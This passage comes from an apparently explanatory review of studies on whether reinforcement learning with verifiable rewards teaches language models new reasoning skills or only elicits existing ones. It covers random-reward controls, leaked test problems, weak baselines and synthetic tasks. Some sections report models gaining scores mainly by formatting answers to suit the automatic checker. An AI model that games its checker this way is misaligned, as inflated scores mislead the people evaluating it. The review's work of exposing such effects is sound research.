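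Similar swaps on MATH500 recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had earlier swapped tokens in both directions wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. Zhang and colleagues describe its findings as similar to theirs.

The trained model chose about four per cent of the tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, since these answers averaged about 6,200 tokens. Those tokens also changed what the base model wrote in between. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens when it worked alone, but with the trained model's tokens included they became nearly as long as the trained model's own answers.

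Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens in these answers were ordinary changes of wording, but some of the others started a check. One answer had reached a total of 809 when the trained model's "Wait" led to a test for double counting, which the base model would have continued without.

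Adding "Wait" more often is not enough to improve the base model, because timing also matters. The trained model uses the word 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting it by a fixed rule, after certain formulas, lowered the AIME score to 4.5%. Timing also mattered for "Okay" in Olmo. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled the MATH500 score, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered the score.

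With 256 attempts, the combined system also solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly isn't. Running two models at every step also takes more computation per attempt. Still, the result suggests that what the training taught is partly separable from the coverage lost in training, meaning problems that the base model solves at least once and the trained model doesn't. A model can apparently benefit from the better choices and keep much of its variety.

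### A cheap substitute for reinforcement learning

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning selects among options the base model already has and teaches it no new capability. The paper compares four pairs of base and trained models on MATH500. The trained model preferred a different token from the base model at 1% to 2.3% of positions in three pairs and at 4% in the fourth. At these positions, the trained model's preferred token was on average about the base model's second most likely. The disagreements clustered where the base model had high entropy, meaning that it was uncertain and spread its probability over many tokens.

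Akgül and colleagues report that using the trained model's choices wherever the two models disagreed reproduced its score exactly. The set-up guarantees this, because both models always took their most probable token. The base model's token was kept only where the trained model would have chosen the same one, so the procedure wrote out the trained model's answer. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a real test because the base model sampled wherever the two agreed and could still produce a different answer. Akgül and colleagues also ran a better test, in which the trained model chose only where the base model's entropy was high. This matched the trained model's score for one pair of models and came close for another, although it missed disagreements at positions where the base model was confident.

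Their figures show that the trained model's choice falls outside the base model's top five at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although they write that it is always among them. At the highest rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain about one such exception, and one unexpected step can be enough to solve a hard problem.

If training mainly needs to correct choices at uncertain positions, it should take little compute. The ReasonMaxxer method has the base model write 20 answers to each of 150 mathematics problems and keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers. It then trains a small adapter once on those 1,000 answers. At high-entropy positions, the training makes a token more likely if it came from a right answer and less likely if it came from a wrong one. Everywhere else, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions.

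| Starting model and training | Average score on six mathematics tests | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 35.1 | |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 41.0 | $600 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.5 | $6,300 |
| ReasonMaxxer | 47.2 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, none | 35.3 | |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 40.9 | $5,737 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.6 | $103,000 |
| ReasonMaxxer | 44.0 | $25 |

The method of Akgül and colleagues is close to a single round of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of answers, although they call it free of reinforcement learning. It uses a checker to judge answers and the same advantage formula as GRPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on correct answers alone raised the MATH500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while training on both correct and wrong answers raised it to 50.2%.

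The results suggest that these reinforcement learning runs used far more compute than their gains required. They are less informative about runs with much larger gains, and some of the scores for rival methods look too low. For example, after one kind of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B rose from 49.7% to 91.6% on GSM8K but fell from 21.6% to 5.0% on AMC 2023, which may point to a problem with answer length or format. All six tests are in mathematics, and the comparison doesn't measure how many problems each model can solve when given many attempts.

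### Features inside the network

Researchers can also look for the change in a model's internal activity. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a line break or a unit of measurement.

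Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used an autoencoder to follow a model through 600 steps of GRPO. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all its later versions, because features from separate autoencoders would not have matched across stages. It has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already been post-trained.

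About ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations and scored its answers in two ways. The strict score requires a correct result inside a particular wrapper, as the training reward did, while the lenient score requires only a correct result.

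| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The training more than tripled the model's accuracy on the strict score, and adding the features recovered all of that gain. But the differences between the lenient scores are small enough to be due to chance, so the model was mostly learning to put its answers where the checker would detect them.

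Longer training had a larger effect. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps without decaying the learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then, 98% of answers had the wrapper, and the strict score had risen from 5.0% to 40.8%. About 30% of the strict gain therefore reflects more correct results, and the rest reflects better presentation.

They also tested whether the base model could already solve the newly solved problems. They used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and picked 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when always choosing the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is a clear but easy case of elicitation, because the base model already solved these grade-school problems in 23.5% of single attempts. AIME problems that a base model solves once in a thousand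 attempts, or never, would be a harder test.

The method is also better suited to finding changes in format than in reasoning. The autoencoder learned from activity at the last token of the problem, just before the model starts to answer, and mostly from a layer close to the output. It left about half of the variation in that activity unexplained.

A separate set of features seems to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features hardly changed it. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. These features stay active throughout an answer in the trained model but fade in the base model. Constant steering can therefore reproduce the formatting, but reasoning seems to depend on activity that the model has to sustain as it works.

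### Small changes to the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after training with seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed noticeably. Runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms changed many of the same weights, more than chance would explain.

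Five per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 350 million parameters, and the changes were spread across nearly all of the model's weight matrices. They were also almost full-rank, so they couldn't be reduced to a few simple patterns.

Akgül and colleagues, however, reproduced nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning with a much smaller change. They trained an adapter to imitate a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had gone through reinforcement learning, using that version's answers to 100 problems. The adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns, a rank of 8 requires 2 × 8 × 1,536, or 24,576, new numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. The adapter changes one such matrix in each of the model's 28 layers, which takes about 688,000 numbers, or 0.04% of the model.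 It scored 48.2% on MATH500, compared with 49.2% for the model it imitated and 23.3% for the base model.

The two findings are compatible because reinforcement learning may make a complicated change to the weights even when a much simpler one would give nearly the same score. But the small adapter was trained to copy a finished model, so its size shows how few parameters the improvement needs without showing how hard the improvement was to find.

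### Does small mean superficial?

Most words in a mathematical solution follow from the problem, the grammar or the previous line. A professor and a second-year student who continued the same half-finished proof would agree on most of the next words, even if only the professor could finish it. So a low rate of disagreement between two models is to be expected whether or not training taught the second one something new. A good comparison would be a model that has clearly learned a new skill, for instance from examples in an invented programming language. If it also disagreed with its base model at only 4% of positions, a rate that low could not show where a gain came from.

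Zhang and colleagues could predict quite accurately, from the base model's confidence alone, the token positions where training had most changed its predictions. Choosing the right token at those positions is harder, and in their experiment the trained model had to do it. So even if changing a few tokens is enough to produce the gain, that doesn't show that the base model already had the capability.

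The base model can be very unlikely to reach a full solution even if the trained model usually just picks the base model's second choice, because the chances multiply across steps. If a solution depends on ten such decisions and the base model makes each one correctly a third of the time, it gets all ten right only about once in 59,000 attempts.

Many of the AIME problems are probably not like that, because the base model solved as many of them in 256 attempts as the trained model did. ReasonMaxxer also improved its models using only their own answers and a checker's verdicts, so the base models' occasional successes already contained useful information about which choices to make. The base models could not reliably tell good choices from bad ones while writing, and that judgement is a large part of what people mean by skill on a long problem.

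## Control experiments: random rewards, leaked tests and weak baselines

RLVR rewards right answers, but it also gets the model used to the prompt, the answer format and the length limit. A comparison of scores before and after training combines these effects. A control run, like a placebo in a drug trial, would keep the problems, the algorithm and the number of steps the same, and remove only the information about which answers are right. The difference in scores between the two runs would then show how much that information contributed.

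### A coin toss in place of a checker

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model its developers specialised for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
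|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 | |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding wrong answers is an imperfect control, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. Random rewards are a much better control. If their effect is subtracted, knowing the right answers accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained on MATH500.

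On AIME 2025, however, whose problems were newer than the model's training data, true rewards clearly outperformed the other reward rules, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Other model families also responded differently. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with true rewards, and random rewards had little effect on the Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models needn't reflect any real improvement in capability.

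It is odd that a coin toss helps at all. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, and a right answer is as likely as a wrong one to get the minus. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, describe the strength of the learning signal with the formula

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. For a coin toss both are 0.5, so J is zero. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on some of the training problems. With 40% of the problems reversed, J is 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, still reached 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing. A weak signal was enough for most of the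 gain, but in that set-up the model did need one.

### Clipping and the habits a model already has

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to a detail of GRPO called clipping. The trainer usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, here 20%, from its value when the model wrote the answer, clipping removes the incentive to move it any further. A token that started at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, but one that started at 85% would have a limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping doesn't restrict its increase. They show that this asymmetry makes the average update nonzero even when rewards are random, and argue that the update favours whatever the model already tends to write.

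Whether training with random rewards helps depends on the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it cannot run the code and has to predict its output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so amplifying a habit of writing code would not help that model.

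This explains the difference between model families well, but clipping seems to be only part of the cause. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the improvement was no longer reliable, though some runs still did well by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping bias can't account for the gains. Clipping makes a model's output less varied, but they found that scores could rise whether variety increased or decreased.

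Code use doesn't fully explain the gains from spurious rewards either. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH500. With true rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in words. The researchers take this as a sign that true rewards taught the model something that the spurious ones didn't.

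### Leaked test problems

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
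| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The end of a problem can be easy to guess when most of it is given. With the first 80%, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which it can't have seen. But guessing would not reproduce the last 40% of a problem exactly more than half the time, so it is safe to conclude that MATH500 was in Qwen's training data.

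Gains from random rewards are likewise large on MATH500 and AIME 2024 but small or absent on AIME 2025. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards brought steady improvement and random ones did not. They conclude that spurious rewards merely help the model retrieve what it has memorised. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened on activity inside the network to find the mechanism, and they argue that its middle layers retrieve stored answers and later layers adapt to them. They also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attribute to format or latent ability.

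Even if a problem has leaked, the model may not be answering it from memory. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers. But it stopped using code when they told the same problem as a different story. The model may have memorised how to approach problems with a particular wording, which would fall between recalling answers and having a general skill.

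### The strength of the starting model

Chen, Li and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how often the starting model is right. If it gets six out of eight answers right, a coin toss will reward one wrong answer on average, compared with three if it gets only two right. Training on random rewards should therefore do less damage to a strong model. But Shao and colleagues point out that when most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. A model's strength is therefore a better explanation for why it might withstand random rewards than for why it improves.

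If strength were the main cause, random rewards should also have helped Qwen on the fresh arithmetic. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the explanation differently, by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same answers and the same random rewards. The test was part of a wider study that uses random rewards to measure what a model is ready to learn.

### Reachability

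Mao and colleagues call this readiness reachability. It is the best average score that training could give a model under stated limits:

Reach(θ) = the highest value, over the allowed training methods A, of E[S(A(θ))]

Here θ is the starting model, A(θ) is the model produced by a fixed budget of training, S is that model's score on the task, and E is the average over repeated runs. The budget limits the data, the rewards and the rules for stopping or choosing a run, so reachability, like elicitation, is meaningful only for a stated budget.

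The paper focuses mainly on methods that never reveal which answers are right, such as random rewards. For the proof, suppose the answer key were replaced with a different one. Training never consults the key, so with the same random draws it would produce exactly the same model. Any gain must therefore come from what the model already contained or from the text of the prompts. The average gain with random rewards is a lower bound on the gain such methods can reach.

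Mao and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B because its developers released checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. The model's training began with pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, followed by mid-training, a shorter phase on selected, more task-focused text. The experiments used one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint produced a set of answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, and the researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set. They ran each of the four combinations of checkpoint and answer set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

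| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical material, so the gain can't depend only on the quality of the answers. The second row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one of its 16 runs gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0%, which alone adds 4.2 points to the mean. The other 15 gained about a third of a point each on average. The last two rows, 13.7 points against 2.9, are better evidence.

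Mao and colleagues then replaced the training problems with randomly chosen tokens. They trained a checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training, with 32 runs in each of two conditions. In one, the prompt also included instructions to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the result on a marked line. The best of these runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. In the other, the prompt contained only random tokens, and every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The same contrast appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. So the model can improve without actual problems, but it needs a cue about what kind of task to practise.

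### Dormant, receptive and autodidactic models

Mao and colleagues followed OLMo-2 through its whole training and found that its response to reinforcement learning changed in three stages. After 34 billion tokens, the model was dormant, and neither true nor random rewards raised its score by more than half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, it was receptive. True rewards raised its score from 2.5% to about 82%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. Early in mid-training, it became autodidactic, or self-taught, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

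A checkpoint's current score is a poor guide to its stage. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same true rewards. When a model reaches each stage also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens, the model reached 97.5% with true rewards on looking up invented facts but only 8.5% on arithmetic. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, did not get beyond the receptive stage at any checkpoint tested.

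The third stage is much less settled than its name suggests. Of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. To produce that average, the other four must have ended between about 8% and 17%, close to where they started. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The three stages appear most clearly in curves that plot the best run at each checkpoint, but reachability is defined as an average.

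Picking the best run also reintroduces the answer key, because the runs have to be graded to find the best one. Choosing one run out of eight conveys at most three bits of information, and choosing one out of 32 conveys at most five. Five bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so a run that climbs from 13.5% to 77.5% is still strong evidence that the model already had most of the ability. But the best run is nearly useless for predicting what random-reward training will do next time.

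The spread may also explain why Wu, Zhang and colleagues reported that random-reward training on fresh arithmetic was unstable and gave no reliable gain, while Mao and colleagues report large gains on fresh problems. Both results could come from a random walk that occasionally lands on a useful habit. Still, the gains on fresh problems show that leaked answers can't be the whole explanation.

It isn't clear how substantial the newly available ability is. The prompt that worked specified where to put the answer, so some runs may only have taught the model to put it there. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers, and they haven't yet compared the models over many attempts. The jump also comes just after the developers switched to task-focused text. This resembles the case of the Olmo-3 model that reasoned well after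 "Okay" because of examples added late in its pretraining.

Comparing true rewards with random ones can show that true rewards work, but not how they work. At the end of pretraining, true rewards beat random ones by 75 points, yet they may not have created a new skill. The model was already right 2.5% of the time at the start, and rewarding those rare successes can make them common.

### How low was the starting score?

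A gain can also look large because the first measurement was too low. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested many released models under one set of conditions. They measured 64.3% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where Shao and colleagues had started from 49.4%. The scores for its general-purpose relative, Qwen2.5-7B, vary even more:

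| Source of the MATH500 scores | Qwen2.5-7B before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi | 4.8 | 75.9 |
| Yue and colleagues | 34.5 | 76.3 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.6 | 77.9 |

These three training runs end within about two points of each other. Their gains are 71, 42 and 13 points, and nearly all of the difference comes from their starting scores.

One common cause of a weak baseline is the chat template, the fixed markers that chat software puts around a user's question. A base model may never have seen these markers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official template considerably lowered the scores of its base models, and that the apparent gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from RLVR mostly brought it up to the level it had already reached without the template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the opposite for instruction-tuned models, which do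 worse without their template. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore put either the base model or the tuned model at a disadvantage.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page from the same project as the random-reward experiment, reports that a prompt irrelevant to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That is almost as much as random rewards added.

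Low starting scores also affect some of the evidence for elicitation. In Karan and Du's experiment, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%. If a better prompt alone brings the model to about 64%, more than half of that improvement may come from fixing the format. Yue and colleagues' main argument is less affected, since their base model solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts despite scoring 34.5% with one.

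Chandak, Goel and Prabhu followed up the re-evaluation by checking seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on spurious rewards. They compared the papers' scores for the models before training with official results and with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers these starting scores were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than its starting model had in a proper test. The comparison isn't entirely even, because some of the official results came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers had not used. But Chandak and colleagues point out that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

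The program that marks the answers can also cause errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when four set-ups of popular mathematics checkers were given the same correct answers, written in different forms, they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The way a program extracts the final answer can shift a MATH score by up to 10 points. A model that learns to write answers in the form its checker accepts gains those points without learning any new mathematics.

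### Small tests and random seeds

AIME has 30 problems a year, so solving one more raises a score by 3.3 points. Scores also depend on the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points across seeds. Changing the sampling temperature also shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing the computing cluster shifted them by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

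Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical of their AIME results. With one run for each model, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so even a gain of 10 could easily be luck. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 2.2, and a gain of 5 points is just large enough to take seriously. Thirty problems from one contest may also happen to suit one model, and correcting for that requires more problems rather than more runs.

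Many papers also compared models under unequal conditions. Some averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, while others relied on one. Limits on answer length ranged from 3,000 to over 32,000 tokens. Since a tight limit can cut off most of a reasoning model's answers, a score taken from another paper is often a poor baseline.

### Which gains survived

Some reported gains were much smaller on re-testing. OpenRS, a set of three small models trained with reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three models, and 28.7% for the model they were trained from, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Of the models trained from this one, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across tests, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with the starting model's 28.7% and 22.3%.

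Reinforcement learning on base models held up better:

| Model | MATH500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, trained from it | 79.4 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 25.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, trained from it | 83.9 | 31.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

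Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, but leaked problems may also explain it, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. A leak can't easily explain the doubled score on Minerva, where the model could complete almost nothing. Open-Reasoner-Zero's rise from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025 is the most convincing result in the table, because the contest was new and the gain is several times the variation between seeds. The base model may still have lost points for its format, but better formatting alone can't solve a competition problem.

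They also found that SFT on reasoning examples gave larger and more consistent gains than reinforcement learning. Many of those examples came from stronger models such as R1, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of a good teacher than for SFT as a method.

### Training on a single example

The most extreme of these results comes from RLVR on a single problem, which the model answers repeatedly. In Shao and colleagues' version, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 26.0 points, nearly as much as training on a full dataset did. One problem can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so the gain must come mostly from elicitation or better formatting.

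The gain from training on one problem with its correct answer is less surprising given that random rewards had already added 21.4 points, which leaves less than 5 for the problem itself. This subtraction is rough because the two runs used different training data. Most models outside the Qwen family gained nothing from the same example, although another example might have suited them better. Results also depend on the training set-up. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% in the set-up of Shao and colleagues, but the model released by the method's original developers, who had added a training term that keeps answers varied, reached 71.2%.

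### What a credible claim of gain needs

The easiest control to run requires no training. Researchers should give the starting model its best prompt, template and temperature, a few worked examples, and the same token limit and number of attempts as the trained model. If the trained model then scores no higher, there is no gain from training left to explain.

If the gain remains, the next step is a placebo run, which trains the model with spurious rewards. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026 recommends making this a standard control. One run isn't enough, since half of the random-reward runs on OLMo-2's early mid-training checkpoint produced no gain. At that rate, a single run would miss the effect half the time, while four runs would catch it at least once about 94% of the time. The report should give the average of all the runs. The real training should also be repeated several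 times, because averaging many tests of one trained model doesn't show whether the training would work again.

Both models should then take a test written after their training data ends, or one with problems that a program has just generated. The comparison should include at least one family besides Qwen, because Qwen's habits and exposure to leaked tests make it unusually responsive to post-training.

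Finally, researchers should release the trained model and every answer it gave, as Chandak and colleagues ask. A score of 49.4% might mean that the model failed about half of the problems, or that it solved many of those and the checker didn't recognize the correct answers. It is hard to tell which from the score alone, but anyone can check by reading the answers.

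## Training with known data or new tasks: when does reinforcement learning add a skill?

Control experiments can show that true rewards matter, but not that a skill was absent before training. Researchers need to know what data the model had already learned from to show that. They can't find this out through repeated sampling, and most developers don't release their pretraining data.

Two kinds of experiment control for what a model saw in pretraining. In one, researchers generate the training data themselves and pretrain a small model from scratch, so they know every type of problem it has seen. In the other, they take an existing model and invent a task that can't have been in its training data. Neither fully rules out that the model already had the skill before reinforcement learning. A model can generalise during pretraining to problems it never saw, so even researchers who know the data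 have to sample from the base model to check what it can already solve. And an invented task may be a new combination of parts that the model has practised many times.

### Problems slightly longer than those in pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on program-generated arithmetic word problems. A typical problem describes how the numbers of schools in several towns depend on each other and asks for one of them. A problem's difficulty is the number of operations it requires. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right, which rules out lucky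 guesses.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. On longer problems, the result depended heavily on the training problems. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, and training on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The gains appeared both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The reward stagnated when the training problems had 17 to 20 operations or fell within the pretraining range.

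The researchers call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems it usually fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. This range is productive because GRPO makes no update when the answers in a group are all wrong or all right. The edge moves as the model improves, so they recommend periodically retesting the model and choosing new problems. They also argue that the edge explains the results of Yue and colleagues, who tested models on mathematics and programming that pretraining had already covered well.

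The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is good evidence that training created a capability, at least when the model gets 128 attempts per problem, but the model may not have learned a new procedure. Small gains in reliability on familiar steps compound over a long chain. If training raised the model's accuracy on each operation from 60% to 80%, its chance of solving a 17-operation problem within 128 attempts would rise from 2% to 95%.

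Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the subject matter. In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems about zoo animals at every level of difficulty, but any problems about schools were of the simplest kind, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both subjects equally. The model failed to extend its reasoning to school problems when they had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they had made up 1%, it learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations.

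That figure isn't a general threshold. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pretraining data but covered every level of difficulty, and the model improved at them substantially even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. The percentage is also hard to apply to larger models. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. If the number of tokens matters rather than the share, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would get the same exposure from a topic that made up 0.001% of its data.

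The relative gain from reinforcement learning was largest, at more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when a fifth of the pretraining data came from the harder end of the pretraining range. When pretraining included more of these harder problems, the base model improved and reinforcement learning added less.

Models could also get past the pretraining range through continued next-token training on worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations. The researchers compared different ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between this training and GRPO. On problems of that length, using most or all of the compute for worked solutions gave the best results. On longer problems, it was better to use most of it for reinforcement learning, though a mixture still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

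### Learning to combine functions

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case for new skills in an existing language model. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeats, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function's code and had it work through examples. They then kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so it had to remember what each function did.

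In the second stage, the model had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another. It trained on combinations of some functions and was tested on combinations of the others. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains the model on the rest with SFT.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
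|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first row shows that knowing the single functions was not enough to solve pairs of them. That model got about 90% of single functions right, so it should have solved around 81% of the pairs if it had applied one function after the other. Reinforcement learning on pairs also helped with longer chains than any in training. On chains of five functions, a model trained on a mix of single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the starting model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

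Yuan and colleagues also had another language model sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for instance by analysing only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the combination, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

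It is less certain that the model had lacked the ability to combine functions. Although these functions were new, Llama must have seen a great deal of code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained it only on single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, reinforcement learning partly repaired damage from the earlier fine-tuning. One could check this by giving the original Llama the functions' code and testing how well it combines two of them.

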